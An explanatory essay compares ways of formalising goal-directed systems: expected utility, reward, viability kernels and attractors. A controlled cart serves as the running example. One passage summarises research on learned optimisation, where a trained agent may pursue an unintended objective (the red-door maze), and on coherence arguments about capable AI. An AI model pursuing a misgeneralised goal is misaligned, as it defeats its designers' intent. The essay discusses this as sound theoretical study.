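# Utility maximisation versus viable sets, attractors and target manifolds as descriptions of goal-directed systems

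## What it means to describe a system by its goal

A goal-directed system reaches much the same result from many starting points and despite interference. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees on mild days and freezing ones, and a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. Biologists, engineers, economists and computer scientists describe such systems partly by what they achieve, and over the past century they have developed several kinds of mathematics for doing so.

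When a system reliably brings something about, these kinds of mathematics represent its goal as different sorts of object. An economist will probably describe the goal as a number to make as large as possible. A control engineer might call it a region to stay inside, or a resting point the system returns to after a push. Researchers who study bodily movement often treat it as a surface of equally good outcomes, so that only errors leading off the surface need correcting. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the goal is a probability distribution, and an agent acts so that its observations match the ones it expects or prefers.

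These answers could be different notations for the same thing, or they could describe different things. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to separate the two possibilities. The syntax of a goal is the form in which someone writes it down. Its semantics is what that form refers to, which they take to be a preference ordering over ways of behaving. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in syntax but have nearly the same semantics. The form still matters, because it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. Abel and Ho list eleven goal languages and call the list incomplete. It includes rewards (numbers received at each step, whose total a learner tries to maximise), constraints, satisficing (settling for good enough) and logical formulas.

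### Basic terms

The state space of a system is the set of all conditions it can be in. A kettle's state space is roughly every combination of water level and temperature, and boiling the kettle traces a path through it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as a driver stopping on red and going on green. A perturbation is a change of state that the system's own dynamics did not produce, as when a gust of wind knocks a cyclist sideways.

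A utility function assigns each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, uses a lottery ticket as an example. A holiday in Greece gets 60,000 and losing the five-euro ticket price gets −7. With one winning ticket in 10,000, the probability-weighted average is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If keeping the five euros counts as 0, someone who maximises expected utility would not buy the ticket. Doubling all the numbers would not change any choice, so a single number has no meaning on its own.

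The remaining terms describe parts of the state space. An allowed region contains the states in which the system is alive or within its limits, such as water temperatures between roughly 22 and 28 degrees for a tropical fish. An attractor is a set of states that nearby paths approach and do not leave, like the bottom of a bowl for a marble. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead there, here the whole inside of the bowl. A target set contains the states that count as reaching the goal. For a driver parking a car, it is every position between the painted lines.

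Attractors, target sets and allowed regions are easily confused. An attractor depends only on how a system moves, so a marble has one whether or not anybody cares where it ends up. A target set depends on what counts as success, and a system may not move towards it unaided. An empty car, for example, will not drift into its parking bay. Formal definitions of an optimising system tend to require both a target set and a wider basin from which the system reaches it. An allowed region is a weaker requirement than an attractor or a target set, because no state inside it has to be better than any other. A system inside the region now may not stay there, so control theorists identify the viability kernel, the part of the region from which some course of action keeps the system inside for ever.

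### Fit, mechanism and origin

Calling a particular utility function, viable set, attractor or target manifold the goal of a system can mean different things. It might be a claim about fit, that the system behaves as if it were pursuing that goal. It might be a claim about mechanism, that something inside the system represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Or it might be a claim about origin, that natural selection, a training process or a designer produced the system because it served that goal. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and much of the argument about goals comes from treating evidence for one as if it settled another.

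*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes three objectives that could be called a trained system's goal. The "base objective" is the one the training process used to select the system. The "behavioural objective" is the one the system's behaviour appears to optimise. The "mesa-objective" is the one the system uses in its own internal search, if it runs one. A system can serve a purpose without such a search. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which was designed to keep water in the bottle and does so, but computes nothing. In another example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could score equally well in training by learning to reach doors or by learning to reach red things. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which it had learned.

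A goal description can fit an animal's behaviour but misdescribe the mechanism behind it. Portia spiders hunt by taking long detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way, as if they had planned the route. Experiments described in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) found that they instead follow a rule of thumb, steering by the horizontal lines in their view. A goal description can also fit behaviour without explaining why it evolved. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, and tests with artificial lamps can confirm that they respond to light. But constant light probably did their ancestors little good in itself. Okasha thinks natural selection favoured the behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light level, such as avoiding predators.

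Fit is the easiest of the three to establish, and on its own it is too easy. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats a system purely as a policy that turns sensor readings into actions. An observer can attribute a goal and beliefs to the system by imagining an environment, with a success signal, in which that policy makes success as likely as possible. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. The paper proves that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. Every deterministic system even has an interpretation under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour, because the observer can suppose that any departure from it would remove all chance of success. Even a brick can therefore be described as having the goal of behaving exactly as it does. The paper acknowledges that such attributions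 will rarely, if ever, be useful, and that its framework does not yet rank useful attributions above the rest.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They criticise a measure that scores a system by how well the hypothesis "it is optimising this utility function" predicts its choices. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse desperate for cheese gets the same score as one wandering aimlessly. Even if there is cheese in the maze, the goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it is hard to say in general how an observer should choose between a goal and a slightly more detailed version of it. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system and that a score for it measures only how well a formal model matches the system.

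No finite set of observations removes the problem of detail, but the conclusion seems stronger than a comparison of descriptions requires. If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, we can test which does better, as with the blue doors. The sceptics and the theorem do show that fitting behaviour already seen is very weak evidence for a description. A description is useful if it is much simpler than a full record of the behaviour and predicts what happens when something changes.

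Claims about mechanism need other evidence. In a standard test, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, but if it stops, that is evidence that some representation of the outcome was guiding the action. Mechanisms also vary in complexity. A thermostat does more than a bottle cap because it contains a set point and compares the room's temperature with it. However, it does not search through possible plans, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser.

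### Purpose as feedback, preference as number

The modern discussion goes back to a paper from the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the difference between the current state of affairs and an intended one. In the paper, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth generalised this idea to machines, animals and people.

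*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition. The paper's central idea is negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. Feedback can fail, as when a machine following a moving light overshoots, receives a stronger correcting signal, swings back too far and misses the light altogether. The paper compares this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their lips.

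"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" contains all three claims about goals but does not fully separate them. It describes purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which is a claim about fit. A page later, it treats the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact rather than an interpretation, because a person who picks up a glass selects the purpose and the muscles follow. That is a claim about mechanism. The paper sets origin aside, since a clock does not count as purposeful even though its designer had a purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reads the paper as fundamentally behaviourist, with even feedback defined by observable inputs and outputs. Nahas considers this a weakness because the purposes of machines derive from the people who make and use them, so machines cannot serve as the model for purpose in living things.

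Later philosophers tried to turn the approach into a strict definition. Ernest Nagel proposed that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from many starting points and by different routes, and that it keeps heading there when something interferes. A marble in a bowl seems to meet both conditions, so Nagel added another to exclude it. Okasha judges that no version of the approach excludes the marble, identifies a single goal for each process, and also accounts for a salmon swimming towards a stream that has dried up. He prefers to look for an inner representation of the goal, but admits that one may not exist in every case biologists want to include.

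In the same years, a different answer, expected utility, was returning to economics. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed it in 1738, and economists took it up in the 1870s, but by the early 1940s it had few supporters left. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in a new form by proving that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to cases where nobody knows the objective probabilities, and on Moscati's account it then dominated the economics of individual choice until at least the 1990s. The torpedo has a condition to reach and an error to reduce, whereas a utility function ranks every outcome, including those that never come about, and contains no signal of how far the chooser still has to go.

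Economists have also argued over whether the goals they attribute to people are more than a description that fits their choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe a behaviourist tradition running through Vilfredo Pareto, Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, in which utilities merely re-describe what people choose. They argue instead that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which are also not directly observed. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, finds that philosophers usually favour the realist view and economists the behaviourist one. He recommends realism for explaining what people do, but thinks advice about what they ought to do requires the behaviourist view.

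### A cart on a track

A simple machine makes the rival descriptions easier to compare. A cart runs on a straight track 10 metres long. Its state is a pair of numbers, its position *x* in metres from the left-hand end and its velocity *v* in metres per second, so its state space is a plane. At every moment a controller chooses an acceleration *a* between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, and the cart obeys

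d*x*/d*t* = *v*, d*v*/d*t* = *a*.

If *x* falls below 0 or rises above 10, the cart runs off the end and is lost. A policy is any rule that turns *x* and *v* into a choice of *a*. A perturbation is a shove that suddenly changes *v*.

In a utility description, the cart's goal is to maximise a number, such as the negative of its squared distance from the midpoint, summed over the run. In a viability description, the goal is to stay on the track, and no place on it is better than another. In an attractor description, the goal is the state of rest at 5 metres, to which the cart returns from a range of positions and speeds. A target manifold could be the line of all states with zero velocity, in which case the controller corrects the cart's speed but not where it stops. In active inference, the goal would be a preferred distribution, perhaps a bell curve of positions centred on the midpoint, which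 the positions observed over time should match.

A cart standing still at 5 metres satisfies the first four descriptions, and nearly satisfies the last if the bell curve is narrow.

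## The case for a single scalar objective

The differences between the descriptions of the cart matter once its controller has to make a trade-off. Suppose the cart is at rest at 1 metre and has to come to rest at 5 metres. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for two seconds and then brake fully for two more. A gentler run takes six seconds. Suppose also that brake faults send the cart off the end of the track in 1% of fast runs and 0.1% of gentle ones. Both runs aim at the same target and usually stay on the track, so specifying the target and the track does not determine which run the controller should choose. Someone has to decide whether saving two seconds is worth an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk. A utility function encodes that decision and every other decision of the same kind.

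### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get such a function out of choices between lotteries. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and pA + (1 − p)C means a chance p of playing lottery A and otherwise playing lottery C. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the four axioms in roughly this form:

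- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both, in which case it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
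- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

Independence is the least obvious of these. If the controller prefers a fast arrival to a slow one, it should also prefer a coin flip between a fast arrival and a crash to a coin flip between a slow arrival and a crash. The crash is the same in both gambles, so it should not affect the choice.

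An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when

Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*o*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *q*ᵢ*u*(*o*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that A and B give to outcome *o*ᵢ.

The cart shows how to build the utility function. Assign utility 1 to the best outcome, a fast arrival, and 0 to the worst, a crash. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between those two is exactly as good to the controller as a slow arrival. If that gamble is a 99.5% chance of a fast arrival and a 0.5% chance of a crash, a slow arrival has utility 0.995. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, so every lottery reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance. The fast run scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the gentle run scores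 0.999 × 0.995, or about 0.994, so the controller should take the gentle run. If the controller were indifferent at 98% instead of 99.5%, it should take the fast run.

The values 1 and 0 for the two extremes were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant changes no decision, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperature. If we set a fast arrival at 0 and a crash at −1,000, a slow arrival becomes −5, the fast run scores −10, and the gentle run still wins with about −6. Squaring the original numbers, however, keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers a slow arrival to about 0.990 and the gentle run to about 0.989, so the fast run would now win. The relative distances between utilities therefore determine which risks the agent accepts.

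A utility function can account for caution without a separate term. If a person prefers €40 for certain to a coin flip for €100 or nothing, the utility they assign to €40 is more than halfway between the utilities of nothing and €100.

### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms. The best-known reason is that someone who breaks them can end up paying for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate would not give up one step in rank for an extra $500, but would give up two for an extra $1,000. So the candidate prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

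The candidate holds the full professorship. The dean hints that $20 would secure the assistant post, and the candidate pays. Another $20 buys the associate post, and a third $20 buys back the full professorship. The candidate now has the original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A candidate who knew the whole sequence in advance would see that taking the associate post leads to paying for the original contract. They would stop at the assistant post, which they prefer to that contract. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the discussion for $20 and leave the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, a free choice between the assistant post and the original contract.

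The candidate reasons backwards. They would choose the assistant post at the last stage, so the real choice at the second stage is between associate and assistant, and they would choose associate. The real choice at the first stage is therefore between the associate post and a full professorship minus $20. If the candidate values the full professorship over the associate post by more than $20, they pay, although refusing the first two offers and keeping the original contract would have cost nothing. Foresight does not prevent this, because the cyclic preferences rule out the free route.

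Violating independence leads to a similar trap. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) adapts an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires *u*($1m) > 0.9*u*($5m). The second requires 0.45*u*($5m) > 0.5*u*($1m), which simplifies to 0.9*u*($5m) > *u*($1m) and contradicts the first.

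To show how someone could profit from this, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects between the two prizes in the first pair, and a coin toss that decides whether the person plays. Before the toss, the person faces the second pair and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss lets the person play, they face the first pair and pay another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have been cheaper whichever way the coin fell.

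One way out is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Gustafsson rejects this approach, and it does sometimes require people to act against what they prefer at the time. But people do keep commitments that have become inconvenient, so this objection seems weaker than the objection to paying $20 for nothing.

Gustafsson gives full money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. A person who violates continuity may pay a penny to remove a chance of disaster, whether that chance is 1% or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but it does not guarantee a loss.

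### From exploitation to expected utility

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, but writers on AI safety have also used money pumps to predict how capable AI systems will behave. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this prediction to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro on self-improving AI systems. Omohundro argued that a system whose preferences do not fit a utility function has vulnerabilities through which it will lose resources without gaining anything. A capable system would presumably remove these vulnerabilities, or its makers or competitors would ensure that only systems without them lasted. Capable systems should therefore come to behave like expected utility maximisers, whatever they want.

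Yudkowsky extends the argument to cases without an exploiter. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, spending a tenth of the transplant money on the machine instead would save more people. When no such improvement is left, the administrator's choices look roughly as if they followed a single price per life, say $500,000, accepting every option that costs less per life and refusing every option that costs more. The claim is only that a utility function fits the choices, so it can hold even if the administrator never thinks of a price or finds the idea repugnant.

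Yudkowsky argues more broadly that many theorems, starting from different assumptions, lead to probabilities and utilities, while no rival framework has comparable support. He admits that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he adds that a machine will still look consistent to people if its remaining inconsistencies are too subtle for them to notice.

### Preferences with gaps

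Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited proves the crucial claim that an agent must either fit a utility function or be open to sure losses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links axioms to utility functions but does not involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is not dominated by any other policy exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, and Thornley doubts completeness.

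An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A utility function cannot represent it, because when two options have equal utility, any improvement to one makes its utility higher.

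Gaps in preferences permit the trades that make up a money pump, but do not require them. The owner of the egg has no preference against swapping it for the album, or against then swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar. Making both swaps would lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley's remedy is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down, so an owner who has given up the egg keeps the album.

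The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can see what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the policy now rules out B because B is worse than A. This would make the agent act against its preferences only if the remaining option, C, were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A in the first place. Bradley reaches a compatible result in *Pick the sugar*, where an agent that cannot compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari can still choose rationally over a sequence of decisions.

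The objection also applies to the other three axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for them assume complete preferences. In the discussion under the essay, a critic replied with a small theorem that if an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, and no series of swaps that returns it to its starting world loses it money, then its preferences contain no cycles. The critic conceded that requiring a price for every swap assumes completeness. By the end, the two agreed on the logic and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by not stating the assumption.

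A more substantial reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences will not last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences play losing strategies and will tend to make commitments that fill the gaps. Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that such agents need not lose. Petersen's agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and excludes any that were beaten at an earlier stage by another of those plans. This rule keeps the agent from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, even when it doesn't know what will happen.

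Petersen also considers whether the rule in effect completes the agent's preferences. A hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off for the water. When unforeseen options appear later, some gaps in the agent's preferences may close in practice, though Petersen proves a limit on how many. A commenter on Petersen's article objected that, under this rule, the agent makes one arbitrary choice at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete.

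The commenter's point reduces the difference that preference gaps make, but doesn't eliminate it. Before the mule sets off, making one bale slightly larger would settle the choice if the mule were indifferent between them, but not if it had a preference gap. An experimenter could therefore test whether an agent has gaps. An agent with gaps can be described by a set of utility functions, and it prefers one option to another only when every function in the set gives that option higher utility.

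### Pressure towards consistency

The other half of the prediction, that capable agents will avoid exploitation, is also open to doubt. Many company boards decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Companies face fierce competition, but boards still vote this way. Presumably few rivals can offer a board the sequence of trades that would exploit such a cycle, or voting has advantages that outweigh the danger.

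The same may hold for AI systems. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control the things the agent wants. Most real exploitation works through lies, threats or superior information, and an agent with consistent preferences is just as exposed to those. Consistency also has drawbacks. Checking every choice against every other takes computing power that a system could use to learn more about the world. And a system with cyclic preferences that designed a consistent successor would have to drop one of its preferences, so the successor would sometimes give something up to get an outcome that the original system considers worse.

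Grace (2021) gives probably the best reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that inconsistency creates pressure to change, without claiming that it makes any behaviour impossible. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Although an observer could always invent a utility function that this sequence maximises, the assistant has a reason to change if it in fact wants to save money and get good memberships but weighs those aims differently in each comparison. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor would have an advantage over it.

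Grace's version of the exploitation argument assumes that agents contain something like preferences, because the pressure it describes acts only on such systems. She does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions after hundreds of thousands of years. The exploitation argument therefore gives some reason to expect capable agents to come closer to maximising expected utility, but does not establish that they will fully do so. The argument is strongest where trades are frequent, losses are easy to measure and someone stands to gain from the agents' mistakes.

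### From utility to reward

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assigns a utility to a complete outcome, such as everything that happens in one run of the cart, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards that arrive one step at a time. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), suggesting that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. "Scalar reward is not enough", a reply from the same year, quotes their view that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

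Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the ordering obeys the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything since the start, so the agent or its designer would need a perfect memory to compute it. Learning algorithms usually work with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

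To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time. Write *t*·A for a future that begins with step *t* and continues with A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

*u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) [*u*(A) − *u*(B)],

where γ(*t*) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on A or B. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it cannot reverse their order or create a difference where there was none. If γ(*t*) is 1, the agent does not mind which of two equally likely futures the step delays.

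The sum of rewards follows in two lines. Rearranging the equation gives *u*(*t*·A) − γ(*t*)*u*(A) = *u*(*t*·B) − γ(*t*)*u*(B). The quantity on each side is therefore the same whatever future follows, so it depends on *t* alone, and we can call it the reward *r*(*t*). Hence, for any history *h*,

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

Repeating this for each later step gives the whole history a utility of *r*(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)*r*(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)*r*(*t*₃) + …. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented in this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and they provide a computer-checkable version of the proof. They fix the utility of the empty history at 0, so only the scale of the rewards remains arbitrary.

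If the cart's reward each second is minus its squared distance from the midpoint, the total reward for a run through 3, 4 and 5 metres is −4 − 1 − 0 = −5 without discounting, and −4 − 0.9 − 0 = −4.9 with a discount of 0.9 per step. The discount comes from the preferences. Someone who cares as much about late steps as early ones has a discount of 1, and a discount of 0 means that nothing after that step counts.

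Some simple goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose the cart has to touch both the 2-metre mark and the 8-metre mark, in either order. From the start, a future that touches only the 8-metre mark is no better than one that touches only the 2-metre mark, since neither completes the task. But if a step that touches the 2-metre mark comes before both, the first future succeeds and the second fails. The difference in value between the two futures has gone from zero to positive, and no discount can produce that change. The problem goes away if the cart's observations include a record of which marks it has touched, because the latest step then contains all the history that matters.

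Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already shown in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that the four original axioms do not guarantee a plain sum of rewards. Without a further condition, which they call additivity, a learner may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that Sutton's hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy their axioms, but leave open whether all goals do.

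Completeness is again a weak point. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must deny that any goals are incomparable. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) accept the theorem but argue that life violates its axioms. Evolution, they argue, produces both grass and grasshoppers, and no single scale ranks one above the other. That seems true, but it does not show that a grasshopper's own preferences are incomplete. Their other argument, that bodily needs act as constraints and so can violate independence, applies more directly to individual animals.

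### Planning and learning

Even someone who doubts that every goal fits the axioms has practical reasons to use a single number. Suppose the cart's controller picks one of three accelerations each second for 20 seconds. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. With a Markov reward, and a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, the controller does not have to compare them all, because the best way to continue depends only on where the cart is now. It can work backwards from the end, using the rule

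*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s*′)],

where *V*(*s*) is the best expected total from state *s* with the remaining time, E is the probability-weighted average and *s*′ is the next state. If we divide the cart's positions and speeds into 1,000 combinations, 20 rounds of this take 60,000 evaluations. The result is a complete policy, with an action for every starting state and after every shove.

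The same equation allows learning without a model of the track. Suppose the learner estimates a total reward of −10 from its present state. It takes one step, receives −1, and estimates −6 from the new state. Without discounting, these add up to −7, 3 higher than the first estimate, so the learner raises its estimate for the earlier state and becomes more likely to repeat the action. The comparison works because rewards and estimates are in the same units. If safety, speed and energy use each had a separate score, an action could do better than estimated on one and worse on another, and the learner would need another rule to decide whether to repeat it.

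This procedure isn't specific to carts, so engineers can use one algorithm for many tasks and change only the reward. That generality is a large part of the appeal for Silver and his colleagues, who regard methods built for several objectives or for particular attitudes to risk as solutions to special cases. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, makes clear that the designer still has to supply the reward. An efficient learner will pursue a badly chosen reward as efficiently as a good one. For the cart, the designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. If each second loses 1 point, the fast run loses an average of 4 points plus 1% of the crash penalty, and the gentle run loses 6 points plus 0.1% of it. The gentle run is better only if the penalty is above about 222 points.

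## The case for viable regions

A designer who only wants the cart to stay on the track needs to know where the track ends, but does not have to assign a utility to a crash. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby began to describe living things in a similar way. An animal has essential variables, such as body temperature and water content, and it survives as long as each stays within limits. These limits enclose an allowed region of its state space. Ashby wanted to explain how an animal could learn to stay inside that region when nobody had worked out the right response to each threat in advance.

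### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show that random changes could be enough to make a system stable. Each of its four units carried a pivoted magnet and sent out a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. That current pushed on the magnets in the other three units, and switches set the direction and strength of each push. With some settings, the magnets came to rest in the centre and returned there when Ashby moved them by hand. With others, they drove each other further and further out.

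When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved its unit's rotary switch to the next position, which changed the unit's connections. Ashby had taken the values for these connections from a table of random numbers, so the next position was no more likely to work than the last. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. If a new combination also failed, the magnet stayed away from the centre and the switch kept moving. When the magnets returned to the centre, the switching stopped and the machine kept its current settings.

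In one test Ashby reversed a connection so that a unit pushed its own magnet outwards, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The switches moved until the magnets were stable with the fibre in place, and the magnets became unstable when he removed it. An ordinary autopilot with its connections to the ailerons reversed would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, but a homeostat in its place would start changing the connections once the roll became large.

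The homeostat only has to detect that a variable has gone too far; it never compares two settings to see which is better. Ashby saw the same pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist Herbert Jennings had repeatedly exposed to grains of red dye. The animal bent to one side, then reversed the water current around its mouth, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Ashby pointed out that the trigger for such changes has to lie inside the lethal limits, or the animal would die before it could make the first change.

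### The viability kernel

Trial and error is safe only if a bad trial does no lasting harm. The homeostat could swing to its limit many times, but the cart fails if it leaves the track even once. Its controller therefore needs to detect which states are already too dangerous, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to answer questions of this kind. Suppose a system in state *x* moves to φ(*x*, *u*) when it takes action *u*, and U(*x*) is the set of actions available there. As Aubin (2011) defines it in *Viability and Capturability*, the viability kernel of an allowed region *K*, written Viab(*K*), contains every state in *K* from which at least one sequence of actions keeps the system in *K* for ever. The regulation map lists the actions that keep this possibility open:

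R(*x*) = {*u* in U(*x*) : φ(*x*, *u*) is in Viab(*K*)}.

A system that starts in the kernel and always takes an action from R(*x*) will never leave the kernel. Aubin also proves that R is the largest map with this property, so it excludes no action that leaves survival possible. Both results hold in discrete time, but in continuous time following the map does not always guarantee survival.

An algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre finds the kernel by removing doomed states in repeated passes. It starts with *K*₀ = *K* and computes

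*K*ₙ₊₁ = {*x* in *K*ₙ : φ(*x*, *u*) is in *K*ₙ for some *u* in U(*x*)}.

Each pass removes the states from which every action leads outside the set left by the previous pass. On a finite grid, the process ends when a pass removes nothing, and the remaining states are the kernel.

Suppose the cart's controller picks an acceleration of −1, 0 or 1 once a second. At 9 metres and 2 metres per second, even full braking carries the cart to 10.5 metres, so the first pass removes that state. At 7 metres and 3 metres per second, full braking keeps the cart on the track, at 9.5 metres and 2 metres per second, so this state survives the first pass. But the first pass also removes the state at 9.5 metres, because the cart cannot stay on the track for another second from there. Coasting from 7 metres is no better, and accelerating takes the cart off at once, so the second pass removes the state at 7 metres.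 *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the same trimming to legged movement, where a state may allow another step and still lead to a fall.

If the controller can change the acceleration at any moment, we can find the cart's kernel exactly. Braking fully from speed *v* takes *v* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the stopping distance is *v*²/2. A cart moving right is viable if *x* + *v*²/2 is at most 10, and a cart moving left is viable if *x* − *v*²/2 is at least 0. At 9 metres, a cart moving right at a speed of 1 needs half a metre to stop, so it can stop at 9.5. At a speed of 2, it needs two metres but has only one, so it is outside the kernel. It is still on the track, but even with full braking it will leave after about 0.6 seconds. The highest viable speed for a cart moving right at 9 metres is √2, or about 1.41.

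The regulation map allows any acceleration well inside the kernel, but only full braking on the curve where a moving cart has exactly enough track left to stop. Aubin's theory can therefore account for a system that seems indifferent to its condition most of the time but reacts strongly near a limit.

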